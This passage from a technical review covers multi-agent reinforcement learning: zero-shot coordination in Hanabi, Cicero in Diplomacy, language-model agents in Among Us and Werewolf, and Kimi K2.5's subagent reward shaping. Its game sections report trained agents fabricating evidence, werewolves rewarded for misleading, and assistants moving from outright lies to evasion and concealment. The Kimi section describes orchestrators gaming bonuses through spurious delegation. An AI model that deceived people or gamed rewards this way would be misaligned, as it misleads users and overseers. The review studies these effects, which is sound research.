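Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score, its score with unfamiliar partners, from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a second training task, in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable, raised it to 22.07. Scores with familiar partners stayed at about 24. Some private conventions survived, since an agent could still use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

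Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. They kept their points even if they lost all three lives. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent can play well with people.

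Other-Play doesn't help when the symbols have no prior meaning. Swapping the two messages is a symmetry of the two-state game, so Other-Play would pair a speaker with a listener whose difference is v half the time and −v the other half. The average reward is then ½ whatever the speaker does, so it doesn't favor developing a code.

Other-Play works better when the game offers a way to communicate that partners don't have to agree on beforehand. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Partners who share a light code earn 10 points, but partners from separate training runs average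 0 because their codes match only half the time. Showing the animal earns 7 points with any sensible partner, so agents trained with Other-Play learn to do that.

### More randomness during training

Other-Play works only if the designers know the game's symmetries. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents, as DeepMind had for Capture the Flag, and tried k-level reasoning, in which each policy learns to respond to the one below it. Neither method gave high cross-play scores. Cui, Hu and colleagues later got competitive results from k-level reasoning by training all the levels at the same time (*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, 2022).

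Forkel and colleagues found an even simpler method. They increased PPO's bonus for random behaviour, and after training they made each agent always take its most probable action. They used a weight of 0.01 for the small bonus and 0.05 for the larger one, or 0.08 with five players:

| Players | Small bonus, same run | Small bonus, different runs | Larger bonus, same run | Larger bonus, different runs |
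|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With four players, changing this one setting raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10 and lowered the score with familiar partners by only 0.25 points. Both kinds of agent had played enough to master the game, so a lack of training can't explain the low cross-play score.

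Forkel and colleagues proved that, for policies stored as a table, a large enough bonus makes exact gradient ascent reach the same policy from any starting point. That policy treats symmetrical options alike, which in the two-state game means babbling. Near the babbling point, the sum u + v is multiplied by 1 + α(1 − 2β) at each step, where β is the weight of the bonus. When β is above ½, the sum shrinks and any code disappears, so all runs agree only because none of them communicates. Hanabi probably avoids this because players can tell each other a lot through the literal meanings of hints.

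The method also fails in some games that do offer a safe way to communicate. If the penalty for showing Bob the animal is 8 points instead of 3, showing it still earns a net 2 points, but the bonus makes Bob's guesses so unreliable during training that Alice learns to end the game for 1 point. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

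Most of these tests pair agents trained with the same code, whereas separate developers would write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 11 variants of the code that all reached a minimum self-play score. Pairs from the same variant averaged 4.89 points in cross-play, and pairs from different variants averaged 4.85. Different random seeds may therefore be a reasonable substitute for different developers, at least when everyone uses the same method, though the study covered only one game and one method.

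### Referential games: more data, harder tasks and larger populations

Referential games are a form of Lewis's signalling game in which the speaker describes items, often photographs. They are useful for studying scale because researchers can change the number of items, the difficulty of the choice and the number of agents separately.

*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni and colleagues, 2022) tested referential games with larger datasets, harder tasks and larger populations of agents. The larger datasets and harder tasks sometimes made reinforcement learning unstable, but standard stabilising techniques worked well. Larger populations alone did not produce codes that worked better on new images. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) also describes the results on populations as mixed, and says that larger populations often don't make codes more structured unless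 researchers add something else, such as differences between agents or a way for agents to imitate each other.

In an earlier study, population size had no clear relationship with success, learning speed or how well agents understood each other. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) suggests that this is because the agents in such studies all learn in the same way, so adding more of them adds little variety. When the researchers introduced differences between the agents, population size had some of the effects that linguists report in human communities.

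The task can also affect the structure of a code. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) had speakers describe sets of items instead of single ones. As the sets grew, similar meanings tended to get more similar messages, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.90 across four comparisons. But Chaabouni and colleagues found that this measure of structure did not predict how well agents handled new natural images. A structured code can also be unreadable to an unfamiliar partner, since two training runs can each use a consistent word for "red" but choose different words.

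### A changing set of partners

A fixed population may also offer a listener less variety as training goes on. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, suspected that its members gradually adapt to each other until they all share one set of private conventions. Their method therefore keeps adding new partners during training.

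In the main game, the listener chose among ten photographs. In each training round, a listener first practised with every speaker in a stored collection. It used meta-learning, which aims to produce weights that perform well after one further update with a particular partner. The newest speaker then trained with this listener, practised on human captions and joined the collection. The researchers trained a speaker with a growing collection of listeners in the same way.

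They repeated the whole process with five random seeds, then paired speakers with listeners from different runs. Accuracy barely fell. With an earlier method that used a fixed population, agents did noticeably better with their own partners, and their results with others varied widely. The new method also came closest to the performance of human pairs when a person replaced the speaker or listener.

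Human language probably explains part of this success. All the agents learned from the same 5,000 captions, which gave separate runs a shared vocabulary and each listener a speaker whose messages had meaning from the start. The fixed-population agents used captions too, so the changing population seems to have contributed as well. But Gupta and colleagues did not test whether a changing population would make invented codes converge. In the two-state game, two populations could still settle on opposite codes.

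### Playing by human conventions

Researchers have recently studied whether Hanabi agents can play with partners that already have their own conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested two-player agents with bots trained on human games and with a hand-written bot that follows the H-group conventions, which many human players use. They also asked language models to write Hanabi-playing programs. Each model could test and revise its program for up to two hours, using only games in which the program played with itself. Some models received a written description of the H-group conventions.

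| Agent | Same run | Different runs | Bots trained on human games | H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, small bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, larger bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, H-group conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
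| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The larger bonus made PPO agents from different runs almost perfectly compatible, but they still averaged only 4.41 with the H-group bot. Compatibility between runs of one algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee compatibility with other partners. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, rather than through private conventions. It did much better than PPO when paired with bots trained on human games, but only slightly better with the H-group bot.

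Claude Fable 5.1 was weaker with familiar partners but much better with the H-group bot, especially after reading the conventions. Reading the conventions slightly lowered its score with the bots trained on human games, which fits the idea that a convention helps only if the partner uses it too.

The last row of the table combines both approaches. A neural network learned through large-scale self-play, with an extra penalty of

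−0.2 log π(a | h)

where a is the action that the language model's program would have chosen after history h. The penalty steered the network towards the conventions, while self-play taught it to play well. Its score with the H-group bot was even higher than the 21.05 that the bot averages with itself. In this game, agents didn't have to choose between high scores with familiar partners and messages that others could understand.

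### Do language models agree on a code?

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that somewhat older language models often choose different conventions, even though they learn from similar text. In the paper's version of the cat-and-dog game, showing Bob the animal guarantees 5 points, but pairs of different models averaged well below that. Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. Each model's written reasoning described its choice as the natural one.

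Alphabetical order was a common way to choose a code, but it depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, while in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). The researchers then gave all the models a short set of principles instructing them to avoid any convention they could swap for an equally good one. This is much the same idea as Other-Play, expressed in words. The models now consistently showed Bob the animal. In other games, the same instructions made them too cautious to form a useful convention with a partner during play.

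Chirra and colleagues got better results with newer models that could test their programs. In Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory, programs from separate GPT-6 Astra runs averaged 7.3 points when paired, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. The models also set new cross-play records on six layouts in the cooking game Overcooked V2. Shared training text may have helped, but probably not through memorised solutions, since Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts when asked.

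The researchers also varied the goal they gave the models in Overcooked V2. When asked for the highest self-play score, more capable models did better in self-play but had a larger performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. When asked for programs that would work with unfamiliar partners, more capable models wrote better ones. Greater capability, like more self-play in Hanabi, made agents better with partners they knew, but their messages became readable to others only with a suitable training objective or conventions that both sides already shared.

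## Diplomacy and Among Us: agents that begin with human language

Human language is the largest set of conventions that an agent and its partners can share in advance. An agent that starts from a language model can already roughly interpret "I saw Green leave the room", so it doesn't need to invent a code. It still has to learn which messages help its side win. Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy, never learned this from the results of its own messages. Agents in a later project with the game Among Us did, because each message was rewarded for its effect on the crewmates' beliefs.

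### Cicero: messages written to fit a plan

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map and compete for its supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders at the same time, and their promises are not binding. A unit can support another player's attack, so players have good reasons both to make deals and to break them.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) argue that self-play alone doesn't suit this game. In a finite zero-sum game between two players, certain self-play algorithms converge to a policy that no opponent can beat on average. Bakhtin and colleagues treat Dota 2 as equivalent to such a game, because teammates can share information without limit. But Diplomacy has seven sides that need each other's help. Even in a version without messages, a self-play method that was superhuman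 in two-player Diplomacy did poorly among several humans, because it had learned norms that its potential allies didn't share.

Cicero therefore learned to talk by imitation. Meta started with a language model with 2.7 billion weights, already trained on internet text. It then trained the model to predict each message in 40,408 online games, about 12.9 million messages in all, from the earlier conversation and the state of the board.

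Imitation alone produces plausible messages that don't necessarily serve a plan. The researchers connected messages to plans by adding an "intent" to each training example, meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. A second model, trained on conversations that seemed truthful, predicted these moves from the dialogue up to that point. The researchers couldn't use the moves the players went on to make, because players lie and change their minds. In a small test, 97% of the predicted intents matched the message, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

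During a game, a planning program supplies the intent and the language model writes a message that fits it. If the plan is for a partner to help Cicero take Bulgaria, the message might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Experts judged 93% of messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the model was given the board but no intent.

The planner predicts what each player will do by assuming that the player's policy π maximises

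u(π) − λ D_KL(π ‖ π_human)

Here u is the policy's expected value, π_human is a model of what people do after the same conversation, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Another player's messages can therefore change Cicero's plans. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England. If England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw and pulled back its own fleet. If England replied with hostility, Cicero attacked.

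Self-play trained the planner's value estimates and policy, with a similar penalty for departing from human play. The self-play games contained no conversations, because simulating them would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. Instead, they used a model of all seven players' moves, learned from human games, which already reflected the coordination that conversation had produced. Training therefore never reinforced messages for leading to wins. Cicero came closest to this with a filter that discarded messages likely to lower the value of its planned moves. Experts preferred the accepted messages to the rejected ones 62% of the time.

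Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

It's less clear how much the messages contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people, who knew that a bot was present, played with Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 games, but because it held three to five of the seven seats, equal skill would have given it roughly 43% to 71% of the wins. It also finished with more supply centres than people who played the same countries, which is better evidence of its strength. The people could usually tell which players were Cicero.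 Citing this study, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) attributes Cicero's success mainly to strategy, so the league result is weak evidence that Cicero negotiated well.

### Why winning teaches little about discussion

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2025) used no human games. They built a text version of Among Us in which four crewmates try to find one impostor. The players move through a small grid of rooms and see only what happens in their own room. Crewmates have tasks to complete and can see nothing while working on one. The impostor kills crewmates one at a time and wins once only one crewmate is left.

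When a crewmate reports a body, every living player speaks twice, using at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) each time. Then they vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The crewmates win if they vote out the impostor or finish all their tasks. Every player is a copy of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion weights in the main experiments.

Crewmates receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus some reward for completing tasks. These rewards carry very little information about any particular message. A crewmate can lose despite voting correctly, or win despite voting wrongly because its teammates outvoted it. The team can also win by finishing its tasks without anyone saying anything useful.

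Suppose a helpful message raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The expected reward rises from 0 to 0.1, but each game still returns +1 or −1, so it takes about 100 games for the noise in the average to shrink to the size of the effect. Free-form messages rarely repeat exactly, which makes the comparison harder. Sarkar and colleagues started from a model that could already identify impostors, but training on the game's rewards soon destroyed this ability, and the model went back to voting for every player with equal probability.

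### Rewards for listening and speaking

Their solution uses a survey. Before the discussion and after each message, the training code asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for, without any effect on the game. Let q be a vote for the real impostor, and h everything a crewmate has seen and heard so far. The listening loss is

−log π(q | h)

A crewmate's loss is about 1.39 when it gives the real impostor a probability of 0.25, and about 0.22 when it gives a probability of 0.8. This is ordinary supervised learning, because training supplies the correct answer at every survey, whoever wins the game.

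For speaking there is no right answer to copy, so Sarkar and colleagues used a reward. They add up the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the real impostor,

B_t = Σₖ πₖ(q | hₖ)

and pay a crewmate that has just spoken the change since the previous survey, B_t − B_t′.

Suppose Green is the impostor and three crewmates are still alive. Their probabilities that Green is the impostor are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. The third crewmate says it saw Green leaving the room where the body was, and the probabilities rise to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.45, which add up to 1.3. The speaker immediately earns the increase of 0.4, even if the crewmates later lose.

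Sarkar and colleagues describe this as a reward for changing other crewmates' beliefs, but their formula also counts changes in the speaker's own beliefs. In the example, 0.05 of the 0.4 comes from the speaker becoming more certain after its own statement. Excluding the speaker from the formula would avoid rewarding it for convincing itself.

The two-state game shows what a reward of this kind can add. In the 70% pair, the score gives the speaker no gradient, but a listener trained with the listening loss would learn the same small difference that DIAL can use. It would give A a probability of 70.8% after message 1 and 69.2% after message 0. In state A, the speaker would then get a reward of about 0.008 for sending message 1 and a penalty of about 0.008 for sending message 0. In state B, the signs are reversed. These rewards push the speaker in the direction it needs, whereas the influence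 reward that Jaques and colleagues used rewards either message in either state. A pair whose messages reveal nothing would still be stuck, but language models that start with English don't have this problem.

Both formulas depend on information that the crewmates lack. The training code has access to the impostor's identity and each crewmate's voting probabilities. The players need neither after training, but training this way is still far from separate learning. The main tests also use one trained policy for three of the four crewmates, so they don't show whether models trained separately could learn to discuss as well.

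### What each reward added

Sarkar and colleagues compared several versions of the crewmates on a two-by-two grid, where each crewmate had four tasks. The impostor and one crewmate always used a model trained only to listen.

| Crewmates' training | Result |
|---|---|
| None (1.5 or 7 billion weights) | Won less than 20% of games |
| Listening only | Could identify impostors, but had not learned how to act or what to discuss |
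| Game rewards only | Clearly better than untrained models, but poor at identifying the impostor |
| Game rewards and listening | Another large improvement |
| Game rewards, listening and speaking | About twice the win rate with game rewards only |

Most of the improvement over training with game rewards came from training the model to listen. In a separate test, listening training alone raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy from 20% to 62%. The speaking reward added relatively little to the win rate. Even without it, crewmates often shared their suspicions, because the language model could already write coherent messages and its teammates had learned to use them.

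The researchers then trained crewmates and impostors in turn against earlier versions of each other. The impostors' speaking reward had the opposite sign, which rewarded them for leading crewmates away from the truth. They learned to imitate the crewmates' style and accuse someone else, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them. The crewmates' win rate still settled at 51% to 56% after a few rounds, depending on the training run.

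### Silence and invented evidence

When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing during discussions. Only the impostor then spoke, so the crewmates voted it out. In other cases, they learned to wait in the starting room, where they would see any murder and could vote out anyone who left. These strategies won nearly every game in the first round of training, but an impostor that knew about them could easily win. Like the Hanabi agents, the crewmates had developed private conventions, using silence or standing still as signals.

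Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate frozen as the listening-only model. It didn't adapt to the others' habits, so the learning crewmates had to remain understandable to a partner outside their convention. The researchers also needed a penalty for drifting from the original language model. When they set the penalty too low, the crewmates' messages turned into random tokens within a few rounds.

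Another failure was that the crewmates sometimes made up evidence. This is consistent with the speaking reward, which a message earns by moving crewmates towards the right suspect, whether or not it is true. In one published discussion, the victim was Purple, but Green said that Red had killed Blue. Blue was alive and spoke next, agreeing that Red was the impostor. Red was in fact the impostor, and the crewmates won. The researchers consider making up evidence potentially dangerous outside the game.

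### Later language-model experiments

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, supports the main finding. It first placed one learning player among fixed language models in six games and rewarded it only for winning. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out hidden werewolves, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. The player did learn from this reward as the Assassin in Avalon, where success depends almost directly on one inference, since the Assassin's side can still win at the end if the Assassin identifies a particular hidden player.

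Zhang and colleagues then rewarded players for identifying hidden roles and for getting others to vote as they intended. The researchers left the game's final result out of the reward and used it only for evaluation. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. In the nine-player version, the trained villagers won 72% to 96% of games against nine opposing models.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the second method also trained every player on one side instead of a single player. It also rewarded events such as voting out a werewolf, which is most of what the villagers have to do to win. A simpler test without training gives clearer evidence that listening has to support speaking. Asking Qwen3-4B to plan its influence on others lowered its win rate in Werewolf from 21% to 12%. Asking it to state its beliefs about hidden roles raised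 the rate to 30%, and asking for both raised it to 34%.

A month later, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, showed that wins and losses can be enough. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate stronger models' turns from games those models had won. It then learned from game results alone, apart from a penalty for unreadable actions. The table gives its win rates against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, in three games used for training and three it had not trained on:

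| Training | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation and 180 updates from game results | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Imitation and 240 updates from game results | 85.6% | 44.7% |

The starting point may explain much of the difference from Sarkar and colleagues' result. Their untrained crewmates rarely won, whereas this model already won more than half its training games after imitation. He and colleagues also played each starting set-up eight times and compared the results, which removes much of the effect of a lucky or unlucky set-up. They didn't test belief rewards, so their result shows only that such rewards aren't always necessary.

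Players on the majority side learned to communicate better. In Werewolf, the Seer, who can secretly check other players' roles, revealed its findings in 63% of cases instead of 35%. But the gains on new games did not last in a second run, which fell back to 38.1% after 180 updates. Self-play with one model on both teams collapsed after about 90 updates. Training was most stable when one player learned beside frozen teammates, similar to the precaution Sarkar and colleagues took with one crewmate.

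*The Stackelberg Speaker* gives stronger support for rewarding speech. In it, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite a player's messages. Before each message, the player's language model lists three replies it wants from the next speaker and three it doesn't. A frozen model with 72 billion weights then estimates how likely each reply is after the rewritten message, and the reward is

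Σ log P(wanted replies) − Σ log P(unwanted replies)

As in Among Us, training uses information the speaker lacks, here the next player's hidden role. In 50-game tests of Werewolf, rewriting raised the villagers' win rate from 18% to 52% and the werewolves' from 80% to 88%. Rewarding only the wanted replies produced most of this gain, while penalising only the unwanted ones produced none. When each player was drawn at random from a pool of different agents, the overall win rate rose by less, from 35.0% to 39.7%. The listeners were capable language models from the start, which may be why a speaking reward helped more here than in Among Us.

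This reward does not depend on whether messages are true, so it helps a werewolf mislead the village as readily as it helps a villager warn the others. A reward for the number of messages is cruder still. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy with conversation, which Cicero's self-play had left out. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent while players were planning moves. Fifty messages therefore earned as much as one supply centre, whatever they contained. Only one of the two training runs they studied improved the model's play.

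Rewarding only the final result doesn't make messages honest either. In He and colleagues' main run, hidden players told fewer outright lies as training went on, but the share of their speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. Such accusations are harder to disprove from the game record than outright lies. A similar shift appeared outside the games, in test conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, while evasion and concealment rose from 27% to 45%.

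## Kimi K2.5: temporary rewards for coordinating subagents

The Diplomacy model that Yan and colleagues studied earned the same small reward for every planning message, whether or not the message achieved anything. Moonshot AI faced a similar problem when it trained a language model to delegate work, so it rewarded delegation only temporarily. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning.

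### One learner and its frozen subagents

The orchestrator, the model that coordinates the work, can search the web and run code like any other agent. It also has two tools for managing subagents. One creates a subagent with a name and a written description of its role. The other gives a subagent a task, and the subagent returns a single message when it is done. Subagents can work at the same time, each with its own memory, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read everything they read.

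In one demonstration, a user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video game footage in 32 files. The orchestrator created 32 subagents, one per file, and later nine more to cut clips. However, its written reasoning refers to a file with instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos, so the demonstration doesn't show that it had learned when to delegate.

Training updates only the orchestrator and treats the subagents' reports as observations, much like search results. The subagents run on fixed, partly trained versions of the model. The Kimi Team chose this design because training everything together tends to be unstable and a shared reward is a poor measure of how well each subagent did. To save computation, the team trained the orchestrator first with small subagents and then with larger ones.

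In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) calls training with frozen subagents Kimi's "first stage", which suggests that the subagents learned later. The Kimi Team does not describe a later stage in which the subagents learn.

Only the orchestrator learns, so this is a single-agent learning problem. The subagents change only when the developers replace them, and they understand English from the start. The orchestrator is therefore like a speaker in the two-state game whose listener already knows the code. It has to learn what to ask for and when, but not what the words mean.

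### Rewards for delegating and for finishing

The reward for a run is

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards a high rate of completed subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ both fall to zero during training.

The first bonus is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. The training algorithm makes several attempts at each task and reinforces the ones that score above their average. If none of the attempts uses a subagent, the comparison can't show whether one would have helped. If some use subagents but give them poor instructions, they may score below average, and the orchestrator learns to delegate less. Berner and colleagues saw something similar in Dota, where agents sometimes quickly learned never to use a new action.

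A temporary bonus can keep the orchestrator delegating while it learns to do it well. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it scores 0.40 working alone and 0.35 when it first tries to delegate. Training on these scores would discourage delegation. A bonus of 0.10 raises the delegation score to 0.45, so the orchestrator keeps practising. If practice raises the task score to 0.60, delegation remains the better choice without the bonus. If the score never passes 0.40, the orchestrator has no reason to keep delegating after the bonus ends.

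The easiest way to game the first bonus is to create many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which the Kimi Team calls "spurious parallelism". The second bonus is meant to discourage this by rewarding subtasks that subagents can complete. But an orchestrator could still collect both bonuses without making progress by assigning trivial subtasks, such as asking 20 subagents to add two and two. Removing the bonuses is therefore an important safeguard.

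Neither bonus has the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues showed leaves the best policy unchanged, so both can change which policy is best while they are active. Once their weights reach zero, the orchestrator is trained only on the original objective. It may still not find the best policy for that objective, because behavior learned earlier in training may persist if it doesn't lower the reward.

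A permanent bonus has a different drawback, which is that it may reward unnecessary calls. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to coordinate larger ones. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and half a point if its average number of simultaneous calls reaches a threshold. They don't describe reducing this bonus during training, so the model may earn more by making several calls on an easy question that it could answer with one. The threshold limits the problem because calls beyond it earn nothing extra. Another part of the reward also falls if the calls cost too much.

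### Critical steps

The Kimi Team also limits how long a run can take, using a measure called critical steps:

Critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 20, 30 and 50 steps. If they work in parallel, the stage counts as 1 + 50 = 51 critical steps. If they work one after another, the total is 21 + 31 + 51 = 103. Splitting the longest job into two equal parts would reduce the parallel total to 31, because the slowest subagent would then need 30 steps.

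This measure encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly, and creating more subagents helps only if it shortens the slowest branch. In this example, a useless subagent that takes 10 steps uses computing power but adds nothing to the count. The limit therefore removes most of the benefit of spurious parallelism but doesn't penalize all of it.

The training tasks also favour delegation, although the prompts don't tell the orchestrator to use subagents. The tasks include searching many independent sources and analysing long documents, which a single agent would struggle to do within the step limit. The tasks and the limit stay in place after the bonuses are removed, so some pressure to work in parallel remains.

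### How the schedule differs from team spirit

Kimi's announcement calls the method "staged reward shaping", which could also describe OpenAI Five's training. Both systems gradually move from rewards that are easier to learn from towards the result the designers want, but they change different things:

| | OpenAI Five | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What learns | One network controlling five heroes | One orchestrator |
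| What the schedule changes | How teammates share rewards | The weight of two extra rewards |
| Total reward for the same behaviour | Stays the same | Falls as the bonuses shrink |
| Rewards at the end of training | Winning, plus points for gold, towers and so on | Task performance |

In the invented example above, the delegated run with a task score of 0.60 earns 0.70 with the full bonus and 0.60 without it.

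Moonshot ended with a reward for task performance alone, whereas OpenAI kept its points for gold and towers. Team spirit would have no effect on Kimi's subagents, because they don't learn from any reward.

### Better scores and shorter runs

The Kimi Team tested the system on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts, and a set of its own tasks:

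| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 alone | With subagents | Best other model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 77.9% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 76.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Moonshot's own tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% | 45.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Much of the BrowseComp gain may come from having more room for text. A single agent failed automatically if its work exceeded the amount of text the model could handle. When the researchers let it discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the version with subagents. The large gain on Moonshot's own tasks is less surprising, because Moonshot designed them to benefit from parallel work.

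The time savings were larger. On WideSearch, the system reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. These figures measure elapsed time, not total computation. On BrowseComp, each subagent could take up to 100 steps, so a run with many subagents could use far more computation than a single agent.

None of these comparisons tests the reward schedule. Accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel both rose during training, but the Kimi Team did not publish a run without the bonuses or one that kept them until the end. The gains could come mainly from having subagents available rather than from the schedule.

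Moonshot also hasn't published the values of λ₁ and λ₂, how quickly they fell, or exactly how it calculates the bonus for parallel work. Zhang concludes that outsiders don't have enough information to reproduce the training. The Kimi Team does give the general loss function and name the optimiser. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the later K2.6 version can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, compared with 100 and 1,500 for K2.5.

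### Coordinating unfamiliar subagents

Outside tests give a less favourable picture. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The orchestrators could not use tools or solve the tasks themselves. They had to work through subagents, which they chose from the same pool of mostly small models from several companies. The table shows half of the models tested:

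| Orchestrator | Average over eight tasks | Finding causes of software failures | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 5.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 7.1 | 35.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

Kimi K2.5 came ninth overall, although it was second at finding the causes of software failures and in a treasure hunt game. Its low score on wide search is surprising because Gao and colleagues took those tasks from WideSearch, where Moonshot had reported 79.0%. The set-ups differ too much to compare the scores directly, but most of the other orchestrators did far better with the same subagents.

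One possible reason is that Kimi K2.5 had trained with subagents based on its own model and learned to rely on their particular strengths. It would then resemble the Hanabi agents that did well only with familiar partners. Testing Kimi K2.5 with its usual subagents in the same set-up would help to check this.

Kimi K2.5 also had the most subagents working at once, on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. One would expect this result if Kimi K2.5 had learned to create subagents more reliably than to divide work well. But it doesn't prove that Moonshot's bonus caused the problem, since Qwen3.5-397B also used many subagents at once.

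Gao and colleagues had a language model rate how well each orchestrator divided tasks, assigned them and combined the results. The orchestrators were weakest overall at combining results, which requires using the reports that subagents send back. Moonshot's two bonuses reward creating subagents and completing subtasks, so only the task score rewards an orchestrator for using those reports well.

The researchers summarised lessons from earlier runs and added them to the orchestrator's instructions. Without any further training, this raised GPT-5.4's score on software failures from 10.0 to 16.4 and on wide search from 38.7 to 41.6. Removing the notes on each subagent model's strengths reduced the benefit most, so an orchestrator apparently gains from knowing its partners, even when they all share a language. But the lessons came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so the improvement may be smaller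 on unfamiliar tasks.

### Training the whole team

Freezing the subagents makes learning more stable but prevents them from learning to write more useful reports. Zhang describes a system, WideSeek-R1, that instead trains a lead agent and its subagents together. Zhang also reports that another project, Dr. MAS, found a standard training method unstable with several agents. Dr. MAS made training more stable by normalising rewards separately for each agent.

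Joint training brings back the credit assignment problem that Moonshot avoided. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure a message's value by replacing it with another and continuing the run to its final reward. They can restart the run from any message because everything the next agent reads is in a written record.

A ranking of alternative messages based on only four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with a more careful ranking based on 16. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. Two of the careful rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to improve on 0.69. When Chen and colleagues used the method to train a team of two agents, it beat MAGRPO, which trains agents on a shared team reward. It also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, a version of PPO with a shared critic, because each replay starts at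 the changed message instead of at the beginning.

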